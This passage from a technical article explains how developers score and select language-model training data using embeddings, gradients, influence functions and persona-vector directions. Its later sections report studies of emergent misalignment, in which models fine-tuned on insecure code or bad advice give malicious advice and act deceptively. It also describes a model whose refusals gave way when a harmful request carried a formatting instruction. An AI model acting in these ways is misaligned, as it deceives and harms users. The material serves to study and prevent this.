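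Ivison and colleagues tested selection on a larger scale than earlier work. Their main pool was the full set of 5.8 million instructions with responses from which the developers of the open model Tülu 2 had drawn their training data. They also tested selection from a random sample of 200,000 examples from this pool. The seven tasks covered general knowledge, grade-school maths, difficult reasoning, questions in several languages, programming, reading comprehension and open-ended chat. The target sets ranged from 8 examples for maths to 500 for reading comprehension. For each task, they selected 10,000 examples and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on them.

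| Method | Average score, pool of 200,000 | Average score, pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS (gradients) | 44.2 | too costly to run |
| NV-Embed-v2 (embedding model) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| GTR (embedding model) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Examples the model predicts worst | 34.2 | 30.4 |

A bigger pool contains more useful examples, but also more useless ones that happen to score well. RDS+ and GTR improved with the bigger pool, while the other methods tested on it got worse. NV-Embed-v2 led a well-known ranking of embedding models at the time, but it did much worse than the older GTR on the full pool, so an embedding model that is good at search is evidently not necessarily good at choosing training data.

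When Ivison and colleagues selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 50.9. Tülu 2's hand-built mixture scored 49.5, and balanced random selection scored 47.5. Training on the whole pool gave about the same result as training on the RDS+ selection. With a newer Llama model and the 4.8-million-example pool behind Tülu 3, RDS+ scored 76.1, against 74.7 for random selection and 73.3 for the official mixture. Only the random baselines were averaged over several runs, so small differences are unreliable.

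RDS+ has to run the language model over the entire pool, however few examples the developer wants. By the paper's formula, choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million takes almost 200 times as much computation as training on them. Choosing 326,000 takes about six times as much, and from about that size up, RDS+ gave better results than using the same total computation to train on random data. A smaller model can do the selecting. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the selector, the average score over eight trained models was 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the best selector. Selectors with 70 billion parameters did no better than the seven-billion-parameter one.

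Using only the last token's hidden state lowered the score on the small pool from 46.4 to 45.4. Comparing only the responses lowered it to 45.1, and comparing only the users' prompts lowered it to 43.2. A developer building a target set of conversations about secrets should therefore take at least as much care over the assistant's replies as over the users' questions.

In a controlled comparison, Nayak and colleagues found that closeness under RDS+ only weakly predicted training results. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports that compressed representations beat RDS+ by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points when used to select 70,000 or 100,000 examples from two million.

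### BETR: extending similarity to a web corpus

Even a small embedding model is expensive to run on billions of web pages. The Apple study *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* gets around this with benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, the method behind the selection by resemblance to benchmark questions described earlier. It has three steps:

1. **Embed the targets and a sample.** The researchers embedded more than 14,000 benchmark examples, each with its answer, and 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool.
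2. **Score the sample.** Each benchmark example ranks the 10 million documents by cosine similarity. A document's score is the best rank that it gets from any example.
3. **Extend the scores to the pool.** A small classifier learns to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest, then scores every document in the pool. By default, the researchers kept the best-scoring 10% of tokens.

A document had to be among the roughly 200 closest to at least one benchmark example to reach the top tenth of the sample. These documents still had cosine similarities of only about 0.5, because web pages do not look much like test questions. A fixed threshold of, say, 0.9 would have rejected nearly everything, which is a good reason to use ranks. Favoring a close match to one example also gave higher average accuracy than favoring moderate similarity to many (62.2% versus 58.2%).

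The classifier in the third step uses only words and word pairs, so BETR's selection also relies on word statistics. A classifier built from a language model reproduced the embedding-based labels more accurately (82.4% versus 75.4%), but models trained on its selections did slightly worse. The Apple researchers could not explain this. They also skipped the embeddings and trained the word-based classifier to separate benchmark questions from web pages. This classifier was right 99.5% of the time, presumably because the two are easy to tell apart, but models trained on its selections were worse.

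The researchers trained more than 500 models to estimate how much computing power each selection method saves. On a lightly filtered web corpus, BETR needed about 55% of the compute that the best existing filter needed to reach the same accuracy on the ten targeted benchmarks, a 1.8-fold gain. On Nemotron-CC, which includes a good deal of rewritten text, the gain was 2.5-fold to 2.8-fold over the two best filters. Compared with no filtering, the gain was 4.7-fold on both corpora. The gain varied a lot by task. On Nemotron-CC, it was 10.4-fold for easy science questions and 1.8-fold for working out what a pronoun refers to.

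Larger models did better with looser filters. For models of the best size for their compute budget, the researchers fitted the percentage of tokens to keep as

$$F(C) = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ten times as much compute therefore calls for keeping about 1.8 times as large a share. Among the four shares they tried, the best was 3% at $10^{20}$ operations, 10% at around $10^{22}$ and, by extrapolation, 30% at $10^{23}$. The trend was weaker on the other corpus, where the best share at $10^{23}$ was still 10%. It was also weaker when they held the model's size fixed and trained for longer. In practice, a developer may have to loosen the filter sooner, because the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens and production models often train on more than 15 trillion.

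Much of the gain disappeared on tasks outside the target. When BETR selected documents from the lightly filtered corpus to target the ten standard benchmarks, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 44.2% on 39 other tasks, the same as with no further filtering. The best existing filter reached 46.3%. On Nemotron-CC, BETR scored higher on those tasks than no further filtering (48.5% versus 45.0%), but the existing filter reached 50.4%.

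Kim and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they tried BETR, which raised accuracy on the benchmarks they targeted and lowered it on their other benchmarks. Their single-word filter beat BETR on the targeted benchmarks in all but one comparison. Embeddings were not reliably better at choosing pretraining data, even though they may capture more of a text's meaning. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) replaces embeddings with a record of which neurons in a language model respond to each text.

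### Choosing the target set

The choice of target set can matter more than the method. The Apple researchers aimed BETR at each of the ten benchmarks in turn and trained a model on each selection. On trivia questions, the model trained on data selected for trivia scored 48.8%, while the one trained on data selected for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 15.6%. The HellaSwag model averaged less over all ten benchmarks than a model trained on unfiltered text (54.1% versus 56.0%). Targeting all ten together gave the best average, 62.3%.

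A target set can also be a collection of respected texts. In the same series of tests, targeting English Wikipedia did no better than leaving the pool unfiltered, and targeting computer code from GitHub did worse. The 39 varied benchmarks made a better target than any of these collections, even though the final test included none of those benchmarks. Increasing the number of benchmarks from one to five did not improve results, but adding more did. So for the confidentiality goal, adding a few settings might not be enough to make the target set general.

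A target set that works with one pool may fail with another. Ivison and colleagues tried target sets that contained no examples from their seven tasks. With the Tülu 2 pool, targeting difficult user requests from the Arena Hard benchmark gave an average score of 50.4, nearly as good as targeting the tasks themselves, and targeting ordinary chatbot conversations gave 47.8. With the Tülu 3 pool, targeting Arena Hard gave an average of 67.3, well below random selection. Compared with targeting the tasks, it raised the open-ended chat score from 80.2 to 84.5 but lowered the reading comprehension score from 90.2 to 66.3.

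Xie and colleagues used DSIR to select training text for each of eight tasks, then tested each resulting model on all the other tasks. The worst-matched text lowered a task's score by 6% on average, and by 30% for a task about detecting partisan news. Text selected for a different task in the same field gave an average score of 82.9, compared with 81.2 for text selected for another field. A developer who lacks good examples for a goal would probably lose less by using examples from a related subject than from a distant one.

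## Scoring by a document's estimated effect on training

A developer can estimate how much training on a document would raise or lower a particular model's loss on the target set, instead of measuring the document's similarity to other texts. This score could in principle distinguish the doctor's essay from the story that praises a leak.

### What one training step does

One training step on a document $p$ changes the loss on a target example $q$ by about $-\eta\, G_q^{\top} G_p$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G_p$ and $G_q$ are the gradients of the loss on $p$ and $q$. The dot product $G_q^{\top} G_p$ can therefore serve as a relevance score for $p$.

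Real gradients have millions or billions of numbers, one for each parameter, but two are again enough for an example. Suppose the target set for the confidentiality goal has the gradient (3, 4), and the five items have these invented gradients:

| Item | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: doctor's essay on keeping a secret | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| A: article on professional secrecy | (24, 7) | 100 | 0.80 |
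| B: article defining fraud | (12, −5) | 16 | 0.25 |
| C: parking regulation | (4, −3) | 0 | 0.00 |
| E: story praising a leak of medical files | (−4, −3) | −24 | −0.96 |

With a learning rate of 0.001, one step on the essay lowers the target loss by about 0.024, and one step on the story about the leak raises it by the same amount. The invented embeddings ranked that story second, but this method ranks it last. The story's negative score also distinguishes it as harmful from the parking regulation, which is useless but not harmful.

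The sign of these scores matters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) distinguishes the most influential examples, which have the largest scores in either direction, from the most helpful and the most harmful ones. D and E are equally influential by cosine, so a developer who selected documents only for influence would get both.

The formula also assumes the loss changes linearly, which is accurate only for small steps. Suppose the target loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. A step on A then lowers it by $100\eta - 312.5\eta^2$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.97 instead of the predicted 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, the step overshoots, and the loss rises by 10 instead of falling by 40. Real learning rates are far smaller than 0.4, but training takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

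### Influence functions

An older formula deals with a whole training run instead of one step. It estimates how the loss on $q$ would change if the developer removed document $p$ from the training data and trained the model again. Finding the true answer takes one extra training run per document. Influence functions estimate it from a single trained model. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and researchers adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score as

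$$I(p, q) = G_q^{\top} H^{-1} G_p.$$

Both gradients are computed at the model's parameters at the end of training. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. Each entry of $H$ measures how fast the slope of the loss with respect to one parameter changes as another parameter changes. A positive score means that leaving $p$ out would raise the loss on $q$, so $p$ was helpful.

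The inverse Hessian adjusts the score for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. Suppose both gradients for a single parameter equal 2, so their product is 4. If the curvature is 4, the training loss rises steeply on either side of the minimum, so removing one document barely shifts the parameter, and the score is 4 / 4 = 1. If the curvature is 0.5, removing the document can shift the parameter much further, and the score is 4 / 0.5 = 8.

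The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store or invert, so practical methods approximate it. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC build an approximate Hessian for each layer from much smaller matrices. The crudest option is to leave the Hessian out and compare gradients directly.

Even an exact calculation would rest on doubtful assumptions. The formula requires a model at a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction, and developers rarely train language models that far. Removing a single document is also an unreliable measure of its effect. Retraining with different random choices can change the result, and removing one of a hundred similar documents may change nothing even if removing all hundred would have a large effect.

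Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether sentences with high influence scores are relevant. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned the people and places in a certain fact. They kept the test cases that only the model trained on all the data got right, and checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores were among those removed. For the easiest pattern, which makes "there are few cars" correct and "there are all cars" wrong, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For facts, at most 35% did. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and comparing gradients without any Hessian was the weakest.

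Many of the other top-ranked sentences were more loosely related. With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. A developer who reads the highest-scoring documents may therefore not see why they scored well.

### How LESS scores a pool

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) turned the one-step formula into a practical method for choosing fine-tuning data, without using a Hessian. Its main additions account for how a model's gradients change during training and for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes.

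Ideally, the scorer would measure gradients at the points the model will pass through in its final training run. But those points depend on the selected data, which the developer has not selected yet. LESS gets around this with a short practice run:

1. Train the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each pass. The training changes only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model. For a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this makes each gradient less than 2% of its full size.
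2. At each checkpoint, compute a gradient for every target example and every candidate. Convert each candidate's gradient into the parameter change that the optimiser would make.
3. Shrink each of these lists to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of random +1s and −1s. Such random projections roughly preserve the relations between the lists.
4. Compare each candidate with the target examples at every checkpoint, and add up the results.

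The conversion in the second step is necessary because developers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that does not simply follow the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's past gradients and of their squares. It then divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a parameter with habitually large gradients does not get a proportionally large step. If $\Gamma$ is Adam's update for candidate $p$, the score is

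$$\text{Inf}(p, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\left(G_q(\theta_i),\, \Gamma(p, \theta_i)\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after pass $i$, $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass, and $N$ is the number of passes. For a target with several subtasks, LESS averages the gradients within each subtask and gives the candidate its best score on any of them.

Xia and colleagues tested these choices with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three benchmarks. Without the practice run, the average score was 46.2, hardly better than the 46.0 from random selection. With it, the average was 49.3, and extending the practice run to the whole pool raised this to 50.5. Using one checkpoint instead of four lowered the average from 49.3 to 47.8. The Adam correction had a smaller effect. With practice on the whole pool, it raised the average from 49.7 to 50.5 but slightly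 lowered the score on one benchmark.

### Why short examples distort dot products

In the invented pool, D's gradient points closer to the target's direction, but A has by far the largest dot product because its gradient is five times as long. Differences in text length can produce this effect, since short texts tend to have longer gradients. An example's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, which partly cancel out, and more tokens allow more cancelling. For example, the average of (3, 4) and (3, −4) is (3, 0), which has length 3 although each of the two has length 5.

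When Xia and colleagues used dot products to select data for a set of difficult reasoning problems, the chosen examples were less than a fifth as long as the pool's average. Training on them gave a score of 37.4, below the 38.9 from random selection. Cosine similarity, which divides out the gradient's magnitude, selected examples of nearly average length and raised the score to 41.5. According to Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, selecting individual tokens instead of whole examples would be a better remedy, but calculating a gradient for every token takes too much compute.

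Cosine similarity can introduce its own bias. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on facts, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They suspect normalisation is the cause, because giving every gradient the same length makes a single name count for more in a very short text. For the confidentiality goal, the heading "Professional secrecy" might outrank a thoughtful essay.

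### What LESS achieved and how later work revised it

Xia and colleagues selected training examples from about 270,000 instructions with responses. The three benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; TydiQA, which tests reading comprehension in nine languages; and BBH, which has difficult reasoning problems. The target sets were small, with nine examples for TydiQA.

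| Model and benchmark | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, TydiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, TydiQA | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B, BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

The best-known claim about LESS is that training on the 5% of the data it selects often beats training on all of it. This was true in five of nine cases, counting those that used a larger Llama 2 model. Mistral scored 62.4 on MMLU before any fine-tuning, so in that case LESS reduced the harm from fine-tuning more than it improved the model.

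The selected examples suggest that gradients can capture something other than subject or language. For a reading comprehension question in Bengali, a word-matching method and a method based on hidden states both chose Bengali texts for unrelated tasks, such as classifying hate speech. LESS chose a reading comprehension question in English. Some candidates had negative scores for TydiQA and BBH, but Xia and colleagues found no obvious pattern when they read the lowest-scoring ones, which included a question about useful items for someone stranded on an island. The clean contrast between D and E in the invented example may be rare in practice.

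In later comparisons, LESS did not always beat similarity scores or even random choice. Other work has questioned the point in training at which LESS measures gradients. Yang and colleagues ran LESS six times with the same pool and target set, changing only the data for the practice run. Any two runs shared between 7.0% and 67.4% of their 500 top-ranked candidates. Models trained on the different selections scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on TydiQA, compared with 62.3 for a model trained on the whole pool. A developer who runs LESS once could get a much better or worse training set by chance.

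Yang and colleagues' own method, TACS, removes this source of chance because its practice run uses only the target set. The scorer records the loss on each candidate at a checkpoint near the start ($\theta_1$) and at the end ($\theta_T$). The score is the relative fall:

$$s(p) = \frac{L_p(\theta_1) - L_p(\theta_T)}{L_p(\theta_1)}.$$

If learning to protect secrets lowers the loss on the doctor's essay from 2.0 to 1.5, the essay scores 0.25. If it raises the loss on the story about the leak from 2.0 to 2.2, the story scores −0.1. The score still depends indirectly on gradients, because the loss on a candidate falls when its gradient agrees with the target's gradient during training. But the scorer only runs the model twice on each candidate and doesn't compute any candidate gradients. The measurement starts after the first training pass because the model may mostly learn superficial things,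 such as formatting, during that pass.

Training for too long on a few examples would make the model memorise them. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues hold out part of the target set and choose the training length at which the gradients on the held-out part and the rest agree most, after subtracting the agreement with general instruction data.

They tested TACS with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and four candidate pools:

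| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Random | LESS | TACS | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.2 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 | 54.4 |
| TydiQA | 42.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 52.0 |
| BBH | 48.6 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 47.3 |

Selection made a large difference only on TydiQA. On the other two benchmarks, the model did best with no fine-tuning, so those results show little about which selection method is better. TACS's saving in computation is clearer. For four pools and three targets, it needed 58 processor-hours, compared with 187 for LESS, and 6.5 megabytes of storage, compared with about 35 gigabytes. But LESS can reuse its stored gradients for new targets, while TACS needs a new practice run and new scores for each one. By Yang and colleagues' formulas, LESS needs less computation than TACS for a single pool with seven or more targets.

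Min, Huang and colleagues (2026) object instead to the Adam correction, which rescales each parameter separately, as if the parameters had independent effects. A LoRA adapter changes the model by the product of two small matrices, so the effect of one parameter depends on others. Their method, *GIST*, drops the correction. It takes the gradients of the target examples after a single practice pass, finds the combinations of parameters along which they vary most, and compares candidates with targets only along those combinations. For MMLU, 150 combinations accounted for 95% of the variation.

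On three small models, GIST raised the average score over the untuned model by 6.2, 4.5 and 1.5 points, while LESS raised it by 5.9, 3.3 and 1.1. GIST scored higher than LESS in six of the nine pairings of model and benchmark. It also took a quarter of the time (13.5 processor-hours instead of 54) and 0.29% of the storage. Most of the time saved came from using one checkpoint instead of four. Xia and colleagues had found that LESS did worse with one checkpoint, but using later checkpoints made GIST worse. In one test on TydiQA, it scored 69.2 with gradients from the first pass and 64.3 with gradients from the fourth. There seems to be no general rule for when a developer should measure gradients.

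Zhang and colleagues reduced the computation in another way, by calculating gradients only for the model's output layer. Their scores correlated positively with the actual reduction in target loss in 19 of 20 model-task pairs, though somewhat less strongly than LESS scores did.

### Finding unsafe examples

Developers can also use these scores to remove documents. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and tested whether different scorers could find them. The target set consisted of 10 to 30 other unsafe examples, so a high score marked a conversation for removal. They ran the test with three collections of unsafe material. In a harder version, they added 66 to 121 conversations in which an assistant refuses a dangerous request.

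They measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which reaches 1 when every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. A random ranking would score about 0.01. These are the averages with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, next to WildGuard, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content:

| Scorer | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
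| Similarity of hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Adding refusals barely affected WildGuard but greatly worsened the results of every method that compared candidates with unsafe examples. A refusal answers the same kind of question as a harmful reply and often uses the same words, and gradients did not reliably separate the two. This makes these methods less promising for the confidentiality goal, where the scorer has to distinguish a reply that keeps a secret from one that reveals it.

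The choice of target text also mattered. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the prepared unsafe answers in the target set with unsafe answers from the model itself, LESS's score on one collection fell from 0.724 to 0.006.

They then removed the 30 conversations that each scorer ranked as most unsafe, retrained the models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. They did this only for the version without refusals. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with the worst possible rating changed as follows:

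| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without the top 30 by hidden states | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Ordinary conversations only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Removing LESS's choices gave a lower rate than using any other filter on all three collections, and also for two smaller models. LESS was worse than WildGuard at recognising unsafe conversations, so it may have been better at finding the ones that did the most damage. But the differences are noisy. On ToxicChat, the model trained without LESS's top 30 did better than the one that had seen no unsafe conversations, which is hard to explain except by chance. The figures average five rounds of answers, not several training runs.

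These tests used so few conversations because the methods are slow. With the eight-billion-parameter model, comparing gradients took 8 processor-hours and LESS took 9, using one checkpoint. At that rate, LESS would need more than 5,000 processor-hours for the 5.8 million examples behind Tülu 2. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, EK-FAC took 12 processor-hours and LESS took 2.5. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run with the larger model.

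### Replacing loss with behaviour

All these scores estimate a change in loss, but Xia and colleagues found that accuracy did not always improve as the loss on their target examples fell, especially for tasks with long answers. Their derivation works for any quantity that has a gradient, so a developer can replace the loss with a measure of behaviour.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then answered 44 unrelated questions ten times each, and another model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it agreed with human values. To get a gradient for misalignment, the researchers weighted each answer's gradient by the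 difference between its rating and the average for its question. Answers rated above and below average therefore had weights of opposite sign, so features common to both, such as being in English, largely cancelled out. The researchers approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC.

Training on all the bad advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of it made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful did not change the rate significantly. Models trained on successive tenths of the data were generally more misaligned as the influence scores rose, including in the middle of the ranking. Comparing gradients without the Hessian worked nearly as well.

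A model rated the advice against rubrics for qualities such as wrongness, potential for harm and overconfidence. These ratings did not fully capture what made an example influential. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but selecting by the ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. For the confidentiality goal, a developer could apply the same influence method to replies that keep or reveal a secret and look for training documents that push the model towards keeping it.

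The scores depended on the model that produced them. For advice about cars, most pairs of models produced rankings that correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative, while repeated runs of a single model agreed at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores worked less well than using Olmo's own scores. Xia and colleagues had found with LESS that a small Llama 2 model chose useful data for Mistral, but that selections by small Pythia models, an older open family, were mostly worse than random for Llama 2. A developer who wants to save money by scoring with a small model therefore has to check that its choices also work for the large one.

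## Scoring by a model's internal representation of traits

Gradient scores take a lot of computation. A developer who wants a model to be more discreet or less flattering can instead score documents using the model's internal representation of that trait. Each layer of the model has hidden states, also called activations, which are the representations that RDS+ compares. Some traits correspond to a direction in the activations, and shifting the activations in that direction while the model writes makes the trait stronger. A document's score is how far its activations lie in that direction. The simplest version only requires running the model over the text once.

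### From contrasting answers to a direction

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. To find a direction for it, a developer gets a model to answer the same questions twice, once sycophantically and once candidly. For question $i$, let $P_i$ be the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the sycophantic answer, and let $N_i$ be the same for the candid answer. Over $n$ questions, the direction is the difference of the means:

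$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i.$$

Subtracting cancels most of what the two kinds of answer have in common, such as their language and subject. But any other consistent difference ends up in $v$ along with the trait. If the sycophantic answers are all more cheerful, $v$ will partly measure cheerfulness.

Models do not always show a trait when a prompt tells them to, so the pairs need checking. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which looked for an altruism direction in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, used GPT-4.1-mini to rate every answer from 0 to 100. It kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less. The choice of layer matters too, and the study used the 20th of 28 layers because the effects there were stable and easy to interpret.

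*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that these directions form early in pretraining, and that a direction taken from a pretraining checkpoint still steers the finished assistant. A developer may therefore be able to score documents with a model that is still in training.

### Comparing the training answer with the model's own

Runjin Chen and colleagues named such directions persona vectors in 2025 and used them to find fine-tuning data that would give a model a certain trait. The simplest way to score an answer is to project its average activations $a$ onto the direction $v$. If $v$ has length 1, the projection is the dot product $v \cdot a$.

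For the confidentiality goal, suppose the direction for discretion is (0.6, 0.8). A training reply with activations (5, 5) then has a projection of 3 + 4 = 7. Here are two invented training replies, along with the replies the model would already give to the same prompts:

| Training reply | Its projection | Projection of the model's own reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to repeat a colleague's secret | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
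| Declines to pass on a friend's diagnosis | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The first reply has the higher projection, but the model already keeps that kind of secret and would learn little from it. The second would change the model more. For this reason, Chen and colleagues subtract the projection of the model's own answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

$$s(x, y) = v^{\top}\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right],$$

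where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer in the training data and $y'$ is the answer the model gives before training. This is the projection difference.

The formula suits conversations better than web pages. The article on professional secrecy (A) and the doctor's essay (D) are not responses to prompts, so only the plain projection applies to them directly. A direction built from an assistant's replies may also work poorly on a statute, which states a duty but doesn't show anyone being discreet.

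### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for these scores because the training data and the bad behaviour have little in common on the surface. According to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material.

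One explanation is that the fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona the model already contains. If so, a direction representing that persona should help find the examples responsible.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on four datasets: misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice, and solutions to grade-school maths problems that contained mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the mixtures, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. They then ranked the training examples by different scores, trained again on parts of each ranking, and compared the ratings.

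They tested both kinds of projection and a score of their own, Concept Influence, which puts a trait direction into the influence formula. An ordinary influence function estimates a training example's effect on the loss for one particular answer. Concept Influence estimates its effect on how far that answer's activations lie along $v$:

$$I_v(p) = \nabla_\theta \left(v^{\top} a(q)\right)^{\top} H^{-1} G_p.$$

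Here $q$ is a test case, and $G_p$ and $H$ are the same gradient and Hessian as before. The change is meant to keep the score from depending on the wording of $q$. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence linked it to material about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression, nearly all from the bad half of the data.

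Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could make a model much more "evil" than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, *Concept Influence* reports an "evil" rating of about 1 with all the data and about 10 with the selected examples. Some of this effect is unsurprising, because half of the full mixture is harmless and selecting by any score that separates the two halves would raise the share of bad examples.

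Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, although Kowal and colleagues describe the two as comparable in their summary. The projections were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. On the faulty maths solutions, the plain projection sometimes failed completely, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

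Kowal and colleagues' derivation of the projection difference from Concept Influence suggests why. It has three steps. The first ignores the Hessian. The second assumes that a push on the activations for the training example produces the same push on the activations for the test question. The third treats the gradient as proportional to the gap between the training answer and the model's own answer, which is plausible but unproven. The second assumption is probably least safe when one text is a maths solution and the other is a question about how to treat people.

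Both projection methods are far faster than Concept Influence. To score 1,000 examples, the plain projection took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to invert the Hessian.

On ordinary data, the simplest score did best. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2 base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the plain projection ranked safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an "evil" rating of 0.8. These "evil" ratings are all tiny on a scale of 100, so the more useful result may be that 5% of the data improved instruction following as much as the full set.

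### Whether some bad examples do more damage than others

Half the data in *Concept Influence* was harmless, so the results reflect both how well the methods tell bad examples from good ones and how well they tell very damaging examples from less damaging ones. The experiments by Paulo and colleagues described earlier tested only the second ability, because all the training examples were bad advice.

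Training on small selections made more difference than removing a fifth of the data. Training on one selection of 5% of the bad advice gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size gave only 20%. When the selected examples were repeated so that training lasted equally long, the top 1% produced most of the misalignment of the full dataset and the bottom 1% produced almost none. Each filtering experiment was repeated with 12 combinations of starting values and data order, so chance is a less likely explanation for the filtering results than in most of these studies.

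Part of the difference comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. The least influential examples may be weaker examples of bad advice, and so teach the task less well.

Paulo and colleagues also mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard, the classifier for unsafe content, scored a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for influence functions. Yet filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate no more than filtering by influence did. For the confidentiality goal, even a perfect classifier of discreet and indiscreet replies would not show which replies would affect the model most in training.

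Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients connect insecure code with the harmful answers models give after training on it. They compared 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and scored each by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of harmful answers from a model already trained on insecure code. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time with a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time with a Qwen model (chance would be 50%). The method needed a misaligned model to supply the harmful answers, so it is more useful for finding a cause afterwards than for screening data in advance.

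### Tracing a behaviour that nobody planned

The interpretability company Goodfire applied trait directions to a problem that arose in ordinary training. Late in its training, the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model went through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers, one marked accepted and the other rejected. The model refused certain harmful requests before this stage, but afterwards it often complied if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

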